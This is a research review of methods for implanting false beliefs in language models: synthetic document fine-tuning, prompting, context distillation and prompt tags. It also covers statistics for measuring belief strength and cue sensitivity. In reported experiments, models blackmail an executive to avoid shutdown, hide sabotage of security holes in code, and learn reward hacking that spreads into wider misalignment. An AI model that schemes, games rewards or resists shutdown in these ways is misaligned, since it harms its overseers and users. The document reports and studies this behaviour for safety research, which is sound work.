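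The first request is for practical help improving a trading algorithm that struggles to predict prices around certain levels. Both the fine-tuned and the prompted model proposed building on Marconi's research and on work by an invented Oxford institute. The second request is about a consequence of the claim, whether a master's programme in finance should require courses in psychology and neuroscience. The fine-tuned and prompted models gave almost the same answer, and both cited a Swiss hedge fund whose predictions had become 23% more accurate. The edited model weighed the arguments for both sides and didn't mention the effect.

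The third request is a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation from a chain of assumptions. The models had to estimate the yearly tuition revenue of programmes in the north-eastern United States that combine psychology with quantitative finance. The fine-tuned model gave $66 million, assuming 68 students per programme and adding income from research partnerships. The prompted model cited the Fibonacci effect as a reason for growing interest but gave $23 million, close to the $23.4 million from the edited model, which never used the claim. One reply per model is weak evidence because such estimates vary between attempts, but the prompted model's reply shows that a model can mention a claim in an estimate without visibly changing the result.

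Across all 24 claims, prompting and SDF both led models to use the false claim in most practical tasks, except when the claim was egregious. The effects of both methods also extended to causal questions and estimates. Mechanistic editing largely failed. Slocum and colleagues also asked open-ended questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, and neither method did worse than in English, although all the training documents were in English. These results fit those of Lampinen and colleagues, who found that models draw inferences well from text in the prompt. They also show that fine-tuning can match prompting when the training documents are broad enough.

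The variety of the documents was the main reason. In one experiment, the researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied only the number of different instructions used to generate them. At one extreme, all 40,000 were paraphrases of the universe context. Models trained on those did about as well on direct questions as models trained on varied documents, but much worse on tasks, consequences and estimates. Park and colleagues also got little from paraphrases of their news items. Varied documents state many of the claim's implications, so the model doesn't have to infer them all itself.

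### Claims under challenge

Fine-tuning and prompting give different results when someone disputes the false claim. Kansas voters in fact rejected the 2022 amendment, with 59% against. In the false version, it passed by 52% to 48% and triggered a ban on abortions after six weeks. When no one disputed this, the fine-tuned and the prompted model both answered that the amendment had passed.

For the first challenge, Slocum and colleagues added a system prompt telling the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false. The prompt instructed it to reason from first principles and "answer according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught". The fine-tuned model still gave the false result, which it attributed to "verified information". The prompted model answered that voters had defeated the amendment and gave its correct name. Across all the claims, the instruction lowered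 the scores of prompted models substantially but those of fine-tuned models only slightly.

In the critique task, the model reads an answer containing the false claim, is told that a different model with some false beliefs wrote it, and must find the error. The fine-tuned model objected to a detail about whether courts were still blocking the six-week ban, then concluded that the amendment had passed. The prompted model identified the false result at once and gave the real one, including the 59%. Fine-tuned models usually missed the false claim unless it was among the least plausible. Both kinds of model found errors more readily when told that another model had written the text than when they treated it as their own.

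Each model debated Claude 4 Sonnet for four turns, which had instructions to point out contradictions and persuade the model that the claim was false. The fine-tuned model explained the narrow margin by high rural turnout and a moderate campaign message, and held its position to the end. The prompted model at first defended the result in the same way but finally apologised for trying to "force a narrative that doesn't entirely add up".

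That concession is weaker evidence than it looks. Claude's main argument was that a campaign for "reasonable restrictions" would hardly have led straight to a six-week ban. This is a poor reason to doubt that an amendment passed, yet the prompted model accepted it, without ever saying that the amendment had failed. Chat models often yield to an insistent user, so it's hard to tell from a debate whether the model doubts the claim or is only yielding. The critique task is more convincing, because the prompted model produced the true result unaided.

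The evidence on longer reasoning includes no comparison with prompting. Slocum and colleagues implanted six false claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that can write out its reasoning before it answers. They lengthened that reasoning in four ways, including asking for up to 30 steps of thought, asking the model to think for as long as a full working day, and forcing it to produce a set number of tokens. They always told it to consider whether its knowledge was reliable and whether the claim contradicted other facts. The amount of reasoning made almost no difference. Models changed sides partway through in at most 10% of cases, and for the more plausible claims, those changes were usually from the truth to the falsehood. In one trace, the model noted that 350°F is common advice for cakes but still settled on 450°F.

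The experiment stopped at about 1,200 tokens of reasoning, because beyond that the model only repeated itself. Slocum and colleagues suggest that training for reasoning may not have taught these models to question what they already hold true. A model with better training in self-criticism might do so.

Wang and colleagues taught models false instructions for four dangerous activities, including making the poison ricin, and then used a prompt with 400 examples to get past the models' refusals. The models almost always gave the false instructions, even though the original model had held true ones. On a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, Sutradhar and Roger found that claims implanted one at a time by SDF held up best under adversarial questions and pushback. By contrast, the prompted original model nearly always named the prompt as its source.

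These comparisons give fine-tuned models an advantage that has little to do with how firmly they hold a claim true. When a prompted model is told that something it was taught is false, the false claim is likely to be a few lines earlier in the same context. A fine-tuned model gets the same warning without that text, so the error could be anywhere in what it has learned. The warning is also accurate for the fine-tuned model but not for the prompted one. Part of the gap may therefore reflect how easily a model can locate the claim.

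A second reservation is that a prompt's effect depends on where it puts the claim. In separate experiments, Slocum and colleagues gave models the whole universe context, either true or false, in several places. Putting it in a system prompt changed the answers least. A simulated web search changed them most. In that setup, the model acted as an agent and the search tool returned the context as a set of web documents. Fine-tuned models gave up much of the implanted claim when the search returned the true version, and the unmodified model accepted the claim to a similar degree in most classes when it returned the false one.

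So one convincing search result can still overturn a trained claim that survives four turns of argument, which matters for any model that browses the web. The main challenges therefore tested prompting where it is weakest, and they do not show how well a claim from a search result would hold up under the same critique and debate.

### Where training falls short

Belief in egregious claims remains fragile even after training on 40,000 documents. A model trained on the cubic law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Wang and colleagues had found the same split in Claude 3.5 Haiku with the side-by-side comparison. In these cases, training did store the new answer beside the old one. Neither prompting nor SDF scored high on the side-by-side comparison for egregious claims. When Slocum and colleagues also gave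 fine-tuned models the best system prompt, agreement with egregious claims fell significantly, perhaps because stating such a claim openly leads the model to examine it.

The unmodified model's answers partly predict which claims will hold after training. Slocum and colleagues gave the model two-way questions before SDF and recorded the probability it assigned to the false option. On most measures, this probability accounted for roughly 60% of the variation in SDF's results across the 24 claims (r² near 0.6). Asking the model to rate a claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted the results much less well. Some information about the model's resistance to a claim apparently appears in its probabilities but not in its ratings.

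Training also needs a minimum amount of text. With 500 documents, the model typically did not adopt a claim. Agreement usually appeared somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about one to five million tokens, whereas a system prompt works with a few hundred tokens. Adding more documents kept helping with egregious claims and with the side-by-side comparison. For plausible claims, the researchers could save money by training repeatedly on a smaller set. But for one egregious claim, that programmers routinely skip any code below an "ignore" comment, agreement on open questions fell from 80% with 40,000 different documents to 50% with 2,000 documents repeated many times.

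In the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, agreement with the implanted claims stayed level or rose with model size, from 1 to 72 billion parameters. Agreement was especially strong in GPT-4.1, the most capable model in the study. Informing models about SDF made no difference, whether the researchers trained them on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post about the method or put the post in the system prompt.

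The scores leave out some answers. For open questions, the grading model marks each reply as closer to the false claim, closer to the truth or ambiguous, and Slocum and colleagues discard the ambiguous ones. Replies with invented details that match neither version count as ambiguous, so a confused model can still get a high score from a few clear replies. Models also often decline to answer questions about events after the cutoff, treating them as beyond their knowledge. Fine-tuned models declined about 20% of the time and unmodified models about 50%, and the score excludes these cases too.

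Suppose each model gets 100 such questions and 60% of its actual answers agree with the false claim. The fine-tuned model has given the false answer 48 times and the unmodified model 30 times, yet both score 60%. Here the exclusion hides an effect of training. In other cases it could exaggerate one, for instance if training made a model evasive on the questions where its old knowledge was strongest. For causal questions, by contrast, a reply that leaves out the false claim generally counts as agreement with the truth, which makes a high score harder to reach.

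### From withstanding challenge to believing

Wang and colleagues define belief as behaving consistently with a claim in a wide range of contexts, so a model that behaves this way believes the claim by definition. But a model that played a part well enough would pass the same tests.

An independent replication in the Alignment Forum post on instilled beliefs illustrates this objection. Its author fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B for three rounds on 10,000 documents claiming that honey spoils quickly because of its sugar. The trained model scored between 48% and 78% on the four measures that Wang and colleagues use, close to their results for egregious claims. A one-sentence system prompt making the same claim did poorly on everything except the easiest multiple-choice test.

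The author then added ten worked examples to the prompt. Each had an absurd claim in the system prompt, such as that Alexis de Tocqueville was the first American president, and an answer that accepted it. With these examples, the prompted model scored higher than the fine-tuned model on all four measures. The examples seemed to work as an instruction to play along, so the author finally just told the model to pretend that the claim was true. With this prompt, the model scored 100% on every measure. Its scores stayed at or near 100% when the author added a warning about false fine-tuning or a description of the real world, both of which Wang and colleagues had used to test their models.

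Nobody supposes that a model told to pretend believes what it says, so a measure on which it scores perfectly can't tell belief from pretence. The post also considers the reply that the belief measures may still be sound when nobody has asked the model to pretend, just as a pregnancy test is a good test even though someone could fool it by adding hormones to the sample. The author accepts this for models as they ordinarily are. The reply is weaker when researchers use the measures to develop ways of implanting claims, because they may select a method that works by getting the model to pretend.

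Slocum and colleagues gave a model almost the same instruction to pretend and got a different result. The prompted model scored well on open questions and multiple choice but poorly once they told it to scrutinise its reasoning, whereas the model trained with SDF still scored well. Both experiments used Llama 3.3 70B. The results may differ because the replication tested only one claim. The wording of the challenge may also matter, since telling a model to give its actual beliefs contradicts an instruction to pretend more directly than telling it that it has learned something false. If so, the result depends as much on which of two instructions the model follows as on what it holds true.

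A better way to tell whether a model is pretending may be to give it a reason to stop. The replication tried this with the claim that bleach is an effective sports drink, using questions from a user who clearly meant to drink it undiluted. A model that is only playing along should refuse, while one that accepts the claim should see no danger. None of the methods, including fine-tuning, scored high. The author's main guess is that the training was too light for such an absurd claim, and a reader suggested that some of the documents may have contradicted it.

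Slocum and colleagues tested more plausible claims in situations where a wrong answer would do real harm. For the subtle claims and those about events before the cutoff, the fine-tuned models kept to the false claim much more often than a model told to pretend to believe it. This is the best evidence in these studies that SDF does more than start a role-play. It depends on the assumption that a model will break character to prevent harm, but the replication found an exception in DeepSeek's R1 model, which went along with harmful requests inside a scenario it had recognised as fictional.

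A model can also act on a claim without accepting it on reflection. Wang and colleagues gave a model secret orders to hide security holes in its code and trained it to accept that human reviewers skip anything below an "ignore" comment. The model sometimes placed such a comment above the hole, which would make the sabotage easy to find. Yet in the side-by-side comparison it almost never judged the claim true. The researchers got the same behaviour by putting the claim in the system prompt, so this kind of trap may work without belief or training.

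A stricter test is whether an implanted claim affects what the model learns next. Wang and colleagues found that further fine-tuning on mathematics left their implanted claims intact, as one would expect of real knowledge. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, went further and tested whether a claim would shape later training in the way its content implies. They studied reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward by cheating, for example by ending a program before any test can fail. Models that learn to do this can become deceptive or harmful in unrelated situations. Telling the model in its training prompts that the cheating is acceptable in this case largely keeps the bad behavior from spreading, presumably because the model then doesn't learn to see itself as doing wrong.

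Jose and Stastny tried to get the same protection from SDF. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents (some 200 million tokens) that present reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then passed tests adapted from Slocum and colleagues. It expressed the view when asked, applied it to related tasks, and kept to it under the adversarial system prompt, self-critique and debate far more than the original model did. It also judged its own cheating more favourably.

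The researchers then trained the model on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so it had to cheat to succeed. If the model had believed that reward hacking is harmless, learning to do it should not have made it worse in other respects. But it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the 200 million tokens of documents. On an average of ten measures of bad behaviour, its separate runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for ordinary reward hackers. Models that had the short reassuring prompt during training scored about as low as models that never learned to cheat, so in this experiment the prompt changed what the model learned in a way the documents did not.

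The model may still have held the view, with the harm spreading by another route. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the association between reward hacking and misalignment, and that this outweighed any protective effect. The view is also a value judgement, while Slocum and colleagues tested only factual claims and name normative beliefs as an open question. Even so, a researcher who relied on the belief tests would have expected the model to respond to further training in the opposite way.

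SDF did steer later training when it had no existing association to override. In a second experiment, the documents linked reward hacking to particular ethical stances that the model had not previously associated with it. Models that then learned to cheat adopted those stances.

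## Training that blurs the line between the two

A third position holds that training also shapes how a model reads its prompt, so further training can change how much prompting and fine-tuning differ. Researchers can train a model to behave as though it had a prompt when it doesn't, or to treat a statement in its prompt as something it already knew. Conversely, they can train a fact into a model so that its use of the fact depends partly on a cue in the prompt.

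### Training a model to match its prompted self

Context distillation moves the effect of a prompt into the model's weights. Askell and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* because their prompt, though useful, took up too much of the context window every time someone used the model. The prompt was 4,600 words long and consisted of 14 invented conversations with a polite and accurate assistant.

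Fine-tuning a model on a prompt has a different effect from giving it the prompt. For example, a model given a list of the numbers from 1 to 63 predicts that 64 comes next. A model fine-tuned on the list learns that such lists are common, but it doesn't predict that a new text will start with 64.

Context distillation instead trains the model, without the prompt, to give the outputs it would have given with the prompt. The loss is

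L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

where C is the prompt, X is text from a large general collection, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the model in training. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For a single token it is Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)), summed over every token x that could come next, where p is the prompted model's probability and q the unprompted model's. It is zero when the two agree exactly, and large when the prompted model expects a token that the other considers unlikely.

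Suppose the prompted model gives "450" a probability of 90% and "350" the remaining 10%, while the model without the prompt gives them 2% and 98%. The divergence is then 0.9 × log(0.9/0.02) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.98), or about 3.2. Training reduces the divergence by raising the probability of "450", but only as far as 90%. Ordinary fine-tuning on a document containing "450" would keep raising that probability towards 100%, because its loss depends only on the probability of the token that appears in the document.

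On many of Askell and colleagues' tests, the distilled model did about as well as the prompted one, although people who chatted with both found the distilled model slightly worse. The prompted "teacher" and the unprompted "student" can also differ in more than the prompt. In *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022), the teacher works through a problem step by step, and the student learns to give only the final answer. Park and colleagues' Self-QA method does something similar for news items, using sampled answers instead of full probabilities.

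*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) applies the idea to whole documents, without the need to write any questions. The method splits a document at several points. The teacher predicts the next sentence from all the text before it, and the student learns to match those predictions from the sentence alone. To do so, the student needs to store some of the information in the earlier sentences.

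They tested this on 5,000 invented news passages that update facts about the world. Before training, Qwen 2.5 7B answered 15.5% of the questions about them correctly. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 40.9% but cut the model's score on hard mathematics problems from 49.9% to 24.5%. Distillation reached 44.2% on the news questions and kept the mathematics score at 44.3%. A gentler fine-tuning run preserved the mathematics score equally well but reached only 36.3% on the news questions. So part of the damage from fine-tuning comes from the choice of loss function and is not inherent in changing the weights.

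These methods train a student model to copy the prompted model, including its faults. In the Kansas example, a student that perfectly matched the prompted model would also drop the false result when told to answer from its own beliefs. In practice, the match holds only for the kinds of text used in training, and none of these studies tests its students with the debates and critiques that Slocum and colleagues use. Context distillation shows that a prompt's effect can persist after the prompt is removed, but it doesn't show that the model now treats the content as known.

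### How far a model trusts its prompt

Developers make a chat model by fine-tuning a pre-trained model to follow instructions, so every chat model has already had training that affects how it treats a prompt. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) found that chat модels were less credulous about bare statements than their pre-trained versions. They tested both versions of three small models on prompts with false facts, such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball". The pre-trained versions followed the prompt in 65% to 87% of cases, and the chat versions in 22% to 37%.

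The difference almost disappeared when the researchers expanded each false fact into a short passage, such as one in which a basketball team drafts Messi. Both versions then followed the prompt at least 88% of the time. This fits the honey replication, in which a one-sentence prompt failed most of the tests. Chat models seem to learn to discount unsupported assertions, and a writer can get around this by adding supporting detail.

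*It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) also finds that chat models mostly follow a contradicting prompt less than their pre-trained counterparts do, but the chat version of Qwen3-8B agreed with the prompt 18.1% more. Sutradhar and Roger ran most of their experiments on Qwen3-8B, so they may have started from a model that was unusually likely to follow such prompts.

Researchers have also trained this behaviour deliberately. *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory* (2022) describes using a model to invent a plausible wrong answer to each question, then substituting it for the correct answer throughout the accompanying passage. Fine-tuning on such passages teaches a model to answer from the text even when the text contradicts what the model has learned. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024), Minder, Du and colleagues trained models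 to answer from either the context or their prior knowledge, as instructed. Given the statement that Paris is in England, the model had to answer "England" when told to use the context and "France" when told to ignore it. Chat versions of three models reached 85% to 95% accuracy.

Minder and colleagues then found a single direction in the activations of one layer that controls the choice. Pushing the activations along it switched a model between the two answers, and the same direction worked in versions without the extra training. Pandere and colleagues found that mostly the same components settle the conflict before and after instruction tuning, though the strength of their effects changes. In these cases, training seems to adjust a mechanism that pre-training had already produced, which may be why relatively little training is needed.

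### A tag that works for any fact

A model can follow a false statement on request without treating it as known. Sutradhar and Roger wanted a model that would treat any fact as known if it appeared in a special tag in its system prompt. Standard SDF needs new documents and a new training run for each claim, and context distillation likewise needs a new training run for each prompt. *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (2023) avoided this by training one model to compress any instruction into a few special tokens, so that a single training run could serve many prompts. Prompt-conditioned SDF similarly uses a single training run to serve many false facts.

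Sutradhar and Roger had Claude models write 10,280 false facts in 31 subject areas, from physics to internet memes, using the same four classes of plausibility as Slocum and colleagues. For each fact used in training, other Claude models wrote articles, textbook passages and scripts that treat it as true, and roughly 200 to 500 of these documents per fact remained after filtering. Sutradhar and Roger trained their main model on 1,025 of the facts, with about 500 documents each, and in separate runs trained on up to 10,000 facts, with 100 documents each. Each document comes after a tag that contains its fact, and the tag doesn't count toward the loss.

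The contextual shadowing that hampered Park and colleagues may be an advantage here. When the false fact is already in the tag during training, storing it in the weights does less to reduce the loss, but a general habit of writing as if the tag were true would reduce it across a thousand unrelated facts.

When trained on documents alone, the model began to mention the tag, and its behaviour changed even when there was no tag. Sutradhar and Roger therefore added documents with true facts in the tag, so that the model would not learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood. They also added ordinary requests with no tag, an empty tag or a tag containing an unrelated fact, each paired with the original model's answer. These examples teach the model to ignore irrelevant facts. They tried three learning rates, which set how much each training step changes the weights. All three worked equally well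 with the tag, but the two higher ones also made the model assert the false facts without it.

All the tests use facts that the model never saw in training. Under the researchers' strict rule, the belief rate is the share of all answers, including ambiguous ones, in which the model acts on the fact without saying that it came from the prompt.

On simple questions about the fact, the original Qwen3-8B had a belief rate of 0.09. Training on 100 facts raised it to 0.65, and training on 10,000 raised it to 0.86. Most of the gain came from the first hundred facts, and each tenfold increase after that added about 0.1. Adding more documents about the same facts had less effect. With 40 training facts, going from 100 to 500 documents per fact raised the rate only from 0.28 to 0.32.

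The headline figures may be slightly too high because they may include some answers that cite the prompt. In an appendix, Sutradhar and Roger report that the rate without such answers is about 0.54 for 100 facts and 0.76 for 4,000. On false claims from two public datasets, which were produced by a different process, the rate rose from about 0.16 to 0.6 over the same range, so some of what the model learns is evidently specific to the style of the facts it trained on.

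The model also used tagged facts in reasoning. In one example, a tag stated that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995, and a user asked how old the company was. The model wrote in its reasoning that it remembered this founding date, assumed the year was 2023 and answered 28. It acted on tagged facts nearly as often as a model trained by SDF on that one fact when answering questions about consequences or making rough estimates, except for events after the knowledge cutoff. In practical tasks, such as debugging code, it credited the prompt far more often.

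Events after the cutoff were a weak point on every test, even though the model has no earlier knowledge that contradicts them. It also has no other knowledge of that period, so it tends to attribute the fact to its only possible source. A false fact about an older event can pass for something learned in pre-training.

When the user challenged the model, tagged facts held up better than facts given in a plain prompt but less well than facts taught by SDF. In the push-back test, the user asks whether the model is sure, then says that authoritative references state the opposite. On a set of 80 facts, the original model still asserted the false fact after both objections in 0.6% of conversations, compared with 47% for the prompt-conditioned model. On questions that assumed the true version, separate SDF models scored highest in every class of fact.

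### Rewarding answers that do not cite the prompt

The main failure was that the model kept crediting the tag, so Sutradhar and Roger trained against this directly with reinforcement learning. The model writes eight replies to a question about a tagged fact. A grading model reads each reply, including the reasoning, and scores it 1 if the model acts on the fact without naming the source and 0 otherwise. Training makes the higher-scoring replies more probable. The training also includes ordinary requests, on which the model earns a reward for matching the original model's answers.

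This raised the belief rate further, to the level of SDF on some tests. On the public datasets, the rate of belief without citing the prompt rose to between 0.74 and 1.00 in three model families. But the share of facts that survived push-back rose only from 47% to 55%, and answers to questions that assumed the truth got slightly worse.

The reward is almost the same as the measure of success, so a higher score could mean only that the model has learned not to mention the tag. Sutradhar and Roger warn of this, and their failed runs illustrate it. An early version of the reward gave some credit to replies that referred to the prompt indirectly. Belief reached 0.95, but on direct questions 78% to 93% of the replies that accepted the fact cited the prompt. In another run, with a higher learning rate, the model nearly stopped writing out its reasoning and scored a perfect 1.0. The final runs avoid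 both faults and use different questions for testing, but they could still have a subtler version of the same problem. The researchers therefore also examined the model's activations and separately checked whether it could still tell real things from invented ones.

They also combined SDF with distillation. They trained a separate SDF model on each fact, then trained one student, with the fact in its tag, on the reasoning and answers of all these teachers. The student came close to the SDF models' belief rates without any reward for hiding the source. But this method needs a reliable teacher for every training fact, which brings back much of the work that the tag was meant to avoid.

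It is uncertain whether the method will work on stronger models. Qwen3.6-27B, the largest model trained, acted on about 90% of tagged facts after training on 1,000 or 4,000 of them. The rate at which it did so without citing the prompt never rose above 20%, so most of the time it was openly following the tag.

The method has not yet been shown to make safety tests more convincing either, which is its intended purpose. In one such test, an AI email assistant learns that the executive who is about to shut it down is having an affair. With no added fact, the trained 27B model used the affair to blackmail him in 13 of 120 runs. It did so in 8 of 120 runs with a tagged statement that the mailbox was real, and in 13 with the same statement in an ordinary system prompt. Neither result is a clear change, and the model seldom suspected a test even without the statement. The training seems to have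 had a larger effect than any of the added facts, since the untrained model blackmailed the executive in about half of its runs.

### Keeping a trained fact in the background

Fine-tuning on thousands of documents about one subject makes a model bring up that subject where it doesn't belong, which Slocum and colleagues call salience. They trained a model on the false claim that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had excellent trial results and unanimous backing for its approval. When a user asked what to consider in choosing a career in healthcare policy, the model's answer mentioned treatments like Relyvrio.

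How salient a claim is to a model is distinct from how firmly the model believes it. Slocum and colleagues told models that they had recently been fine-tuned on something false and asked what it was. The models sometimes named the implanted subject, but they did so about as often when told that the information was true. They seem to name whatever is most prominent to them, with no sign that they have recognised an error.

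The masked marker in front of each training document is meant to reduce stray mentions of the subject. Without it, training on documents about Relyvrio teaches the model to predict the subject at the start of any text. The marker lets the model learn to predict the subject only after the marker, which users never type. The ordinary web pages mixed into the training data reinforce this distinction because they contain neither the marker nor any mention of the drug. Together, the two measures greatly reduced stray mentions and left the claim almost as firmly implanted, though the models still raised the subject somewhat more often than the original model did.

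The marker resembles Sutradhar and Roger's tag but has nearly the opposite effect, because it is the same for every document and contains no information about the claim. The model still has to store the claim in its weights, and only its tendency to bring the claim up depends on the prompt. When Slocum and colleagues trained on the marker as well instead of masking it, the models accepted the claim less, especially on the harder tests.

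Keeping a fact in the background can stop a model from using it when it should. In 2026 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, reported that its SDF models often recalled an implanted fact when asked about it but didn't use it in the tasks where it was supposed to matter. The models used the facts more when the researchers dropped the marker and, in some experiments, the web pages. The researchers also wrote documents that were more closely related to the test. If the task was to rework a program in the language TypeScript, a general statement that European regulators prefer defensive programming might have no effect, while a document about what those regulators require of TypeScript code was more likely to have one.

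The most effective remedy was to put the test's own prompts before the training documents, which tied the fact to the situation where it was needed. This badly damaged some models' ability to hold a conversation, and the researchers largely gave it up. The method also weakens the test as evidence of generalisation, because a model that uses a fact in a situation it trained on may not use it elsewhere.

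Slocum and colleagues had more success with practical tasks, but they chose tasks to which the claim was relevant and tested mainly on the model they had used to develop the method. Apollo's experience suggests that success on practical tasks depends on how strongly the task cues the fact, and that a high score on direct questions doesn't guarantee it.

### Using a prompt and training together

Adding system prompts to Slocum and colleagues' models, which were trained with synthetic document finetuning (SDF), gave no reliable gain. The prompts helped only marginally with subtle claims and events before the knowledge cutoff, and they made the models less likely to accept egregious claims. If training stores a fact and a prompt helps the model recall it, the combination should work better than either method alone.

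Context distillation can have the same problem. In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) distilled prompts into models, then tested the models with the prompts restored. On a set of medical questions, the prompt raised Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy from 60.0% to 73.2% before distillation. The distilled model scored 74.8% without the prompt but 65.3% with it. In 8 of the 14 combinations of model and task they tried, restoring the prompt lowered accuracy and changed many answers that had been correct without it.

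This can happen because the loss compares the student without the prompt to the teacher with it, and does not constrain the student's outputs when the prompt is present. Wang, Chen and colleagues added a second term that penalises any difference between the student's outputs with and without the prompt, taking the unprompted output as the standard. On the medical questions, accuracy with the prompt rose to 75.3%, and the term reduced the number of overturned answers in 12 of the 14 cases. The term lowers performance when the prompt still contains something the student has not learned. In a small navigation game, the distilled model's win rate with the prompt fell from 86.5% to 70.1% when the term was added.

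## How sensitivity to a cue is measured

When Wang, Chen and colleagues restored a distilled prompt and counted the answers that changed, they were measuring cue sensitivity, with a whole prompt as the cue. The same calculation works for a date or a one-line label. For a chosen answer a, such as "450°F", the sensitivity is

S = P(a | cue) − P(a | no cue)

with the question, the model and all its settings the same on both sides. If a model answers 450°F 80% of the time, but only 10% of the time when a label marks the source as false, S is −0.70. This describes stated answers only, and researchers need other tools, such as probes, to study what lies behind them.

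For longer answers, researchers usually estimate the probabilities by sampling. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which tests explanations of models' behaviour, samples ten answers with the cue and ten without, and keeps only questions on which at least 60% of the cued answers agree with the cue. This filter suits the paper's purpose, but the average S over the remaining questions would be too high, because a question is more likely to be kept if its cued answers happen to agree with the cue unusually often.

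Differences in probability can be misleading near 0 or 1. A rise from 50% to 51.9% is the same size as a rise from 98% to 99.9%, but in the second case the other answers have become twenty times rarer. The log-odds version reflects this:

S_log = log[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − log[p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

where p₁ is the probability with the cue and p₀ the probability without it. The first rise comes to 0.08 and the second to 3.0. If all ten sampled answers agree, the log-odds are infinite, so researchers either use token probabilities or add a small amount to each count.

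Log-odds can also reveal effects too small to change the model's choice. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-32B decide whether biographies described a professor or a nurse. Changing the person's gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. Yet swapping gender changed the model's choice only 0.7 percentage points more often than harmless rewording did.

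An average of S over many questions can be near zero even when many answers change. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) gave six open models the same test questions under different dates from 2024 to 2026. Between two dates, a median of 6.6% of answers switched between right and wrong, but accuracy moved by only 2.3 points because most switches cancelled out. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) avoids this by taking, for each physics problem, the largest fall in the log-probability of the right answer across several edited versions. It counts the model as sensitive if that fall is at least 0.5, which cuts the probability to about 61% of its earlier value or less. However, the largest of several falls will usually be above zero even if the edits only add noise.

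To compare prompting with fine-tuning, one subtracts one sensitivity from the other:

D = S(prompted) − S(fine-tuned)

### Where the cue is

A cue can be in the information or in the later question. "The following is false" above a paragraph about baking is in the information, whether the paragraph is in a prompt or a training document. "Today is 5 December 2026" before the user's question is part of the question. The two kinds of cue are easy to confuse in a prompt, where they may be a few lines apart and the model can use either while it answers.

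Researchers can measure a fine-tuned model's sensitivity to a cue in the question by asking it the question twice, once with the cue and once without. To measure sensitivity to a cue in the training documents, they have to train two models, one with the cue and one without, and keep the starting weights, the order of the documents and the training settings the same.

Zahran and colleagues changed the date in the system prompt, using 64 training examples, and compared the first gradients, which determine the direction in which training initially moves the weights. For Llama 3.2 3B, a date chosen for its large effect gave a gradient with a cosine similarity of 0.19 to the original, where 1 means the same direction. Random dates gave about 0.67. The researchers detected no difference in the trained models' behaviour, so a cue can alter training without measurably changing the answers, at least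 on this small scale.

The formula for S does not distinguish useful from unwanted sensitivity. If the date changes, a model should change its answer about someone's age, but should not write shorter code because the month is December. Researchers therefore need to decide in advance which answers should change, and also include questions whose answers should not. A model that becomes more sensitive on both kinds of question is not necessarily better at using dates.

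### A worked example

Suppose researchers test eight false claims, with and without a label marking the text as false. They collect 50 answers per claim in each condition. These invented figures show how often the model gives the false answer:

| | No label | Label | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim in the prompt | 80% | 10% | −0.70 |
| Claim taught by fine-tuning | 90% | 80% | −0.10 |

D is −0.70 − (−0.10) = −0.60, so the label has a much larger effect on the prompted model. In log-odds, calculated from the same averages, the two sensitivities are −3.6 and −0.8. Both scales show a larger effect on the prompted model here, but they can rank effects differently. For example, a fall from 50% to 30% is larger in percentage points than a fall from 99% to 90%, but smaller in log-odds.

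The uncertainty should come from how much D varies between claims. Suppose the eight values are −0.90, −0.85, −0.80, −0.70, −0.55, −0.45, −0.35 and −0.20. Their standard deviation is 0.25, so the standard error is 0.25/√8, or 0.09. The 95% confidence interval is about −0.81 to −0.39. Treating all 1,600 answers as independent would give a standard error of 0.035 and a much narrower interval, −0.67 to −0.53.

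The narrower interval would be wrong for claims in general, because 50 answers about cakes still concern only one claim. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a sample from a larger population and warns against pooling repeated answers. The same problem arises when several questions share a passage, and on one reading test the correct standard error was three times the naive one. In the invented example, testing 32 claims would roughly halve the standard error, whereas unlimited answers per claim would reduce it only to about 0.08.

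Rewording a question doesn't make it a new one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses six paraphrases of most questions but treats each question as a single unit. Slocum and colleagues also use the right unit, since their error bars show the standard deviation across facts. But that standard deviation measures how much the facts differ, not how precisely five or nine facts estimate the average for a class.

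### Controls

A model may change its answer because of what a cue means or just because the prompt changed. Yang and colleagues compared these effects in DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical exam questions. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of the answers, and rewording one sentence without changing its meaning changed 14.1%. The difference was not statistically significant, so the 14.9% alone does not show gender bias.

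The paraphrase has to change about as much text as the cue does. On one question about whether patients could manage at home, increasing the share of tokens that paraphrases altered from 5% to 60% raised the share of Llama 3.1 8B's answers that changed from 6% to 14%. With matched paraphrases, Yang and colleagues found a significant effect in only 5 of 120 tests of gender and writing style, although an earlier study had reported that models were sensitive to both. This comparison may be slightly too strict, since a paraphrase can accidentally change the meaning. The 100 patient descriptions are also too few to rule out small effects.

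To test a label, researchers can also put an irrelevant line of equal length in its place. For example, they could replace "the following is false" with "the following is typed". If the irrelevant line lowers the rate of false answers by 5 points and the label lowers it by 70, about 65 points are due to the label's meaning.

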